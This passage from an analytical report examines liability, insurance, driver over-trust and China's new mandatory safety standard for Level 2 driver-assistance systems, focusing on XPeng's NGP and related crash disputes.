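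In February 2026, the Supreme People's Court had confirmed in a guiding case that drivers remain legally liable when they use assistance systems, according to Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). On 7 September it dealt with the manufacturer's side in *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), a 24-article opinion on disputes involving AI. The opinion sets out how courts should apply existing laws and creates no special regime for driver assistance.

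Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026) quotes the clauses on cars and the commentary that court officials published with them. A court first divides responsibility among the road users under the ordinary traffic rules. It then asks, for each one, whether the cause was the driver's conduct or a vehicle defect. If a defect caused the crash, an injured party can claim from the manufacturer or seller.

If a defect in a car with driver assistance and the driver's fault both contributed to the same harm, the injured party can sue the driver and the manufacturer or seller together. Under article 1172 of the Civil Code, each pays a share that matches their responsibility, or an equal share if the court cannot work out the proportions. For example, if a court attributed 30% of a 100,000-yuan loss to a defect, the manufacturer or seller would owe 30,000 yuan. According to the commentary, this matters most when the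 driver cannot pay and the insurance does not cover the full loss.

In the X9 case, the clause on joint claims would mainly help the truck's owner, who could sue both Tang and XPeng. Tang would have to bring his own product-liability claim. The lawyer Tian Yongwei explains in Legal Daily's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026) that such a claim only requires showing that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the accident, so Tang would not need to prove that XPeng had been careless.

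Proving a defect is still difficult. Tian's examples of defects include a system failing to brake or to recognize an obstacle when it should have. But a Level 2 system can miss things without being defective, and XPeng's manuals list many things its cars may miss. Tang would probably have to show that the lane change or the stop was unreasonably dangerous even for a system with those published limits.

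In the GX case, the driver of the black car may have the strongest reason to sue XPeng, because that driver bears the full cost under the police finding. The driver also has even less access to the GX's log than Hong does.

The opinion does help with access to crash data. To establish the cause of a crash, a court can require whoever controls the data, including the manufacturer, to hand over true and complete event records as far as the case needs them. 每日经济新闻 seems too hopeful in suggesting that the opinion might end the practice of blaming the driver when the assistance switches off a second before impact. Ji Xuehong, an auto-industry researcher whom the newspaper had interviewed earlier, argued that the side with more information should also carry more of the burden of proof, but the clauses on cars don't require that. Someone also has to sue before a court can demand the records, and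 suing costs much more than filling in a form at a dealer.

A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations that occur while an automated-driving function is active. But 每日经济新闻 reports that cars with only driver assistance would count as non-automated vehicles, so a driver in Tang's position would still be responsible for NGP's lane change. The draft went to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, for a first reading on 25 August 2026, and was then open for public comment. In late November, Legal Daily still described it as a draft that had had its first reading.

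### XPeng's compensation service

XPeng also sells owners financial protection through its "Smart Assisted Driving Peace of Mind Service", launched in 2025. It costs 239 yuan a year and pays up to 1 million yuan, according to Gasgoo's *The "Three Hurdles" of Smart Driving Insurance* (2026). For NGP and LCC, cover starts when the driver activates the function and ends five seconds after it disengages. The owner must first claim on their commercial car insurance, and the service covers the remainder.

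Tang apparently hadn't bought the service, 新刊财经 infers. If he had, the crash would have fallen within the cover period on either account. Tang's account implies that he ended NGP by braking at 11:50:35, in which case the cover would have lasted until 11:50:40, two seconds after the impact. XPeng's account is that the assistance was still partly in control about a second before the truck hit.

Tang had compulsory insurance, which could pay for the truck, and belonged to a vehicle "safety pool", a cheaper substitute for commercial insurance. He had no policy covering damage to his own car, and the pool told him it couldn't pay. Because he had no commercial insurer to pay first, XPeng might have rejected his claim or deducted what a commercial policy would have paid.

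The service would have paid little if the car had been properly insured. If a policy had paid 95,000 yuan of a 100,000-yuan repair, for example, the service would have owed at most 5,000. The 1-million-yuan cap matters mainly in much worse crashes, where losses exceed the owner's policy limits. BYD, a larger Chinese carmaker, promised more in May 2026. It said it would pay the full direct losses from at-fault crashes involving qualifying models while its city navigation function was in proper use, with no cap and no effect on the owner's next insurance premium.

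Any such scheme depends on somebody reading the car's log. The Shanghai Motor Vehicle Inspection Center, a testing body, does this as a third party for three sub-brands that Gasgoo does not name. It checks vehicle logs and dashcam footage, then reports whether a claim qualifies and, if not, why. It issued more than 500 valid reports in 2025, and 95% of claims passed. The reports are used to determine eligibility for payment, not to find defects, but a similar check of the GX's log could at least have shown Hong when NGP switched off and what was applying the brakes.

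## Driver monitoring, misuse and over-trust

Every Level 2 system depends on the driver to notice what the car misses. The P7 driver in Ningbo said he was distracted and did not notice the stopped car. The assistance may contribute to such distraction, because when the car handles nearly everything, the driver has to watch for events that rarely happen.

### How over-trust develops

*Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, by Liu and Hiraoka of Nagoya University (2019), defines over-trust as trusting a system with a task it cannot do. The paper distinguishes trust, which is a state of mind, from reliance, which is behavior. By this definition, a driver who uses NGP for three hours relies on it heavily but may never over-trust it. The driver over-trusts NGP when they assume the car will stop for a road sweeper it can't recognize.

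Drivers may misunderstand what a function is for, such as by expecting ACC to brake like AEB, which is presumably why XPeng's manual calls ACC a comfort function. They may also misunderstand how a function works. A driver who doesn't know that lane centering needs visible markings may trust it on a road where the markings are worn. Drivers may also overestimate the sensors, for example in glare or heavy rain.

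Experience does not reliably correct these mistakes. Drivers learn what a car will do by predicting its behavior and seeing whether they were right, and a smooth trip confirms the prediction even if nothing difficult happened. After 5,000 km without a failure, a driver can be 95% confident only that the system fails less often than about once every 1,700 km. A system that failed once every 10,000 km on average would still complete those 5,000 km without a failure about 60% of the time.

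Liu and Hiraoka also draw on risk homeostasis theory, which holds that drivers behave less carefully when the risk they perceive falls below the risk they accept. A driver who feels safe because of NGP might therefore look at a phone for longer. Psychologists dispute how much people adjust their behavior in this way.

Experiments since the 1940s have found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as the watch goes on, often within the first half hour. A driver who knows NGP's limits well can still lose attention while supervising it.

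A driver who has been looking away takes over late, because they have to find the hazard and work out whether the car is responding to it before they brake or steer.

Liu and Hiraoka cite a fatal US crash in 2016 in which the driver of a Level 2 car had held the wheel for 25 seconds of the preceding 37 minutes, about 1% of the time. It is reasonable to infer over-trust from such extreme reliance, but the paper is theoretical and includes no experiment. Liu and Hiraoka also argue that nobody can observe over-trust directly. Drivers usually recognize it only afterwards, and a car cannot measure a state of mind, so a monitor has to use outward signs, such as where the driver's hands and eyes are, or whether a foot moves toward the brake when the vehicle ahead slows.

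### Misuse in China

China introduced its new mandatory standard for Level 2 systems partly because of frequent crashes caused by misuse, according to *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准发布* (孙博洋, 2026), which also cites uneven product quality and unclear system limits but gives no figures. *Research on the Latest Domestic and Foreign Regulations of Automobile Products* (Yang, Zhu and Wen, 2025) names inattentive drivers and misuse as new risks of navigation-guided assistance, but it analyses regulations and does not study drivers.

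Public concern grew after a Xiaomi SU7 crashed in March 2025, killing the driver and two passengers. *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* (Ge, 2025) attributes the crash to the driver's misuse of the assistance and reports that it also raised concerns about exaggerated advertising. Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring, including the drunk man in the Supreme People's Court's guiding case who had gone to sleep in the passenger seat.

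These cases and statements show that serious misuse happens in China, but not how common it is or whether XPeng owners are better or worse than other drivers. The usual research methods would only partly answer these questions. Surveys depend on people admitting that they look away. A simulator can stage the same failure for every participant, but an hour in a laboratory cannot reproduce the trust that builds up over months of ownership. The most useful evidence would come from cameras in XPeng owners' cars that record where they look from their first week with NGP onward. The recordings would need to cover driving with and without the system on the same roads.

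### Distance driven and crash rates

The Daily Car News' *Xpeng says Chinese drivers use its NGP assistance system* (2026) reports XPeng's claim that its Chinese drivers use NGP for more than half the distance they drive. If that is right, these drivers now cover more distance supervising the car than driving it themselves. Heavy use does not by itself show that they over-trust the car, since a driver can use NGP for 90% of a trip and watch the road throughout.

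It is also unclear whether the figure covers every XPeng in China, only cars that have NGP, or only owners who use it. Road type matters too, because a driver who covers 60% of their distance on highways and uses NGP for 85% of that would use it for just over half of their total distance without ever switching it on in a city.

Calculating a crash rate for NGP takes more than the share of distance driven with it on. XPeng would have to publish the number of crashes with NGP on, including those within a few seconds of it switching off, and divide by the distance driven with it on. Press reports cannot provide the crash count because they mostly cover crashes that were severe or that an owner complained about. If 400,000 cars each drove 15,000 km a year, half of it with NGP, they would cover 3 billion km with the system on. A handful of reported crashes over that distance would look like an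 excellent record, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the real number was five or 5,000.

Even a correctly counted rate can mislead if the comparison group is wrong. Suppose NGP makes no difference to safety, and cars crash once per million km on highways and four times per million km in cities. If 80% of NGP driving is on highways but only 20% of manual driving is, the results would be:

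| | Highway share | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|
| With NGP | 80% | 1.6 |
| Manual | 20% | 3.4 |

With these invented numbers, NGP would appear to halve the crash rate even though it had no effect on safety. A fair comparison would match road type, weather, time of day, car age and preferably driver.

### Euro NCAP's assessments of XPeng's monitoring

Euro NCAP has assessed driver monitoring on two XPeng models. Both the P7 and the G9 monitored the driver's eyes directly in the 2023 ratings, but they recognized different things:

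| Assessment | What the monitoring detected | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| P7, October 2023 | Drowsiness, sleep and long distraction, from 20 km/h | Short distraction and phone use |
| G9, December 2023 | Drowsiness and sleep, from 30 km/h | Distraction |
| G9 with XPILOT ASSIST, 2025 | Hands off the wheel, and fatigue | Distraction |

The G9's driver monitor scored no points in Euro NCAP's 2023 rating, but Euro NCAP later graded the car's highway assistance system, XPILOT ASSIST, "Good" overall. That grade combines several criteria, and the G9 did well on some of them. It checked that the driver's hands were on the wheel, locked the driver out of the system after repeated warnings, and came with a handbook and promotional material that described the system's limits correctly.

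A "Good" grade therefore doesn't mean good attention monitoring. A G9 driver could pass the hands check with one hand on the wheel while looking at a phone in the other. Euro NCAP also found that the car would not make a controlled stop in its lane if the driver stopped responding, and that it showed the system's status clearly but outside the driver's direct line of sight.

The results don't apply directly to XPeng's cars in China. *XPENG opens public NGP ride-along experience in Paris* (Monika, 2026) reports that XPeng was offering demonstration rides in November 2026 while still working toward its first European deliveries of NGP, so the G9 grade covers a system that does less. Chinese cars may have better monitoring, since they have had NGP for years and get different software. Monitoring may also be more important in those cars, because a car that changes lanes and takes exits by itself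 leaves the driver with less to do.

The X9 manual for Thailand is the closest guide to XPeng's current cars. The hands-off alerts it describes would, on their own, leave the same gap as the G9's.

### Training, lockouts and advertising

The X9's in-car safety exam can correct some of the misconceptions that Liu and Hiraoka describe. An owner who has learned that the car doesn't recognize traffic cones has less reason to trust it at roadworks. The exam does much less to prevent fading attention, because passing it once doesn't help a driver stay alert in the second hour of a dull trip. It also does little for safety if a spouse or friend who never took it can drive with the functions already unlocked.

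In June 2026, XPeng's chief executive said he wanted customers to pass a test before using what Auto Express called autonomous-drive features. The title of Ingram (2026), *China's XPeng enforces special driving test for users of autonomous cars*, suggests that the requirement was already in force, while the summary says only that he wanted it. Both could be partly right, since the X9 manual from the same month already includes an exam. A new test would add most if it covered takeovers in a moving car as well as knowledge of the rules.

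XPeng's lockout on the X9 interrupts misuse but hardly penalizes it, because it lasts only until the driver shifts into Park. A driver who ignores the alerts can pull into a service area, shift into Park and get the assistance back almost immediately.

Advertising can undo some of what the exam teaches. Early publicity called the P7 "L3 autonomy-ready", which encouraged buyers to expect the car to watch the road for them. 车德钢 (2026) writes in *脱手五秒就报警*, a self-published car column, that on 16 April 2025 the industry ministry told nearly 60 company representatives not to exaggerate or make false claims, and to inform customers properly. He adds that labels such as "L2.9" and "quasi-L3" are no longer allowed, and that XPeng's launch event at the 2025 Shanghai auto show no longer mentioned "City NGP".

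Dropping the name was a modest change, and XPeng has not entirely changed how it markets the system. It later used the "L2+" label and claimed a twentyfold safety gain without explaining the figure. Both make the system sound more capable but give drivers no information about what it will miss.

### What GB 47955-2026 requires

China's first mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems (Xinhua, *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026). NGP belongs to the last group. Unless another source is named, the clauses described below come from the industry ministry's September 2025 consultation draft, and the final wording may differ.

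Above 10 km/h, the car must check both the driver's hands and the driver's gaze, and nobody may switch these checks off while the system is active. If the car cannot monitor gaze, it must not change lanes by itself. The monitoring in the G9 that Euro NCAP graded would not meet these requirements because it did not detect distraction.

Before the system can start, the car must confirm that the driver has completed training and has read and understood the instructions. 徐佩玉 (2026), in *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范*, reports that the final standard also requires drivers to reconfirm this periodically. The draft refers to the driver, not the owner, so the requirement should also cover people who borrow a car.

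#### Warnings and the safe stop

A driver who looks away gets a series of increasingly urgent warnings. Only 车德钢 gives the timing of every stage, and the table converts his figures into distance at a steady 100 km/h:

| What happens if the driver keeps looking away | Time since looking away | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | 5 s | 139 m |
| Stronger alert | 8 s | 222 m |
| Warning to take control immediately | 13 s | 361 m |
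| The car begins to stop itself | 23 s | 639 m |

Stopping takes at least another 96 meters, because the draft limits braking in the lane to 4 m/s² unless the car has to avoid a collision. In total, the car could travel more than 700 meters with nobody watching the road.

These stages suit a driver who has fallen asleep or become ill, but they offer much less protection to one who looks down at the wrong moment. At 100 km/h, a car travels 111 meters during a four-second look at a phone, which sets off no alert. With hard braking, the car needs only 64 meters to stop from that speed. The driver could pass the last point at which braking would have helped before the first alert sounds.

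The safe stop is an advance on the European G9. The car turns on its hazard lights and chooses a place to stop, such as its own lane, the lane to the right or the emergency lane. A system that can start lane changes itself must also be able to change lanes during a safe stop on a highway or expressway.

Press accounts disagree about when hands-off alerts begin. 华龙网's *智驾“强标”日前发布，明年1月实施* (2026) and 车德钢 put the first alert at 5 seconds, followed by a stronger one, while the headline of 南方网's *智驾新国标明年落地* (2026) puts a warning at 10 seconds. The draft defines a prompt to hold the wheel separately from a warning to take control immediately, so the two figures most likely describe different stages, though only the final text can confirm that.

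Drivers who keep ignoring the warnings lose the assistance for at least 30 minutes. According to 车德钢, the lockout follows one safe stop or three stronger alerts within any 30 minutes, and the driver cannot cancel it manually. This is much stricter than the X9's lockout, which ends when the driver shifts into Park.

#### Obstacles and the return of control

华龙网 reports that a car travelling at 80 km/h must recognize a stationary obstacle 120 meters ahead and brake smoothly to a stop. The Ningbo driver said he had also set his speed to 80 km/h. Stopping within 120 meters from that speed takes an average deceleration of only 2.1 m/s², so recognizing the obstacle early is harder than braking. From 120 km/h, it takes 4.6 m/s², so a pass at 80 km/h would be weak evidence of how a car performs at the highest highway speeds.

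The full program includes 46 track scenarios and at least 72 hours of road testing. Under the draft, testers run each track scenario once, so a car could pass any one of them by luck. To have an even chance of passing all 46 at the first attempt, a car would need to succeed about 98.5% of the time in each scenario. Such a car could still fail one time in 67, which would be far too often for a driver to stop watching.

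The draft also has rules that bear on the 2026 disputes. A car's wheels may not reach the lane line until at least three seconds after the lane-change procedure starts, unless the car is avoiding an imminent collision. By XPeng's own timeline, the X9 was 55% of the way through its lane change about three seconds after the system's decision, so it may have reached the line too soon. Drivers must also be able to override the system's speed control by requesting more acceleration than it is producing, as the GX owner says he tried to do. But the assistance may not interrupt AEB, so it would still matter whether AEB or the assistance was braking the car.

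#### Data recording and deadlines

Cars must carry a recorder for the assistance system, and under the draft the system cannot start unless the recorder is working. The recording period includes the system's change from active to inactive, the moment that owners and XPeng have disputed. 华龙网 reports that the recorder must resist tampering, which should make the records better evidence.

The safeguards will take time to reach drivers. The April 2026 draft gives models applying for new approval 13 months after the standard takes effect to comply, and already approved models 25 months, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. If the final text keeps those periods, the deadlines will fall in February 2028 and February 2029. Both deadlines apply to models seeking or holding approval, so the P7s and X9s already on the road will probably keep their present monitoring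 unless XPeng updates it.
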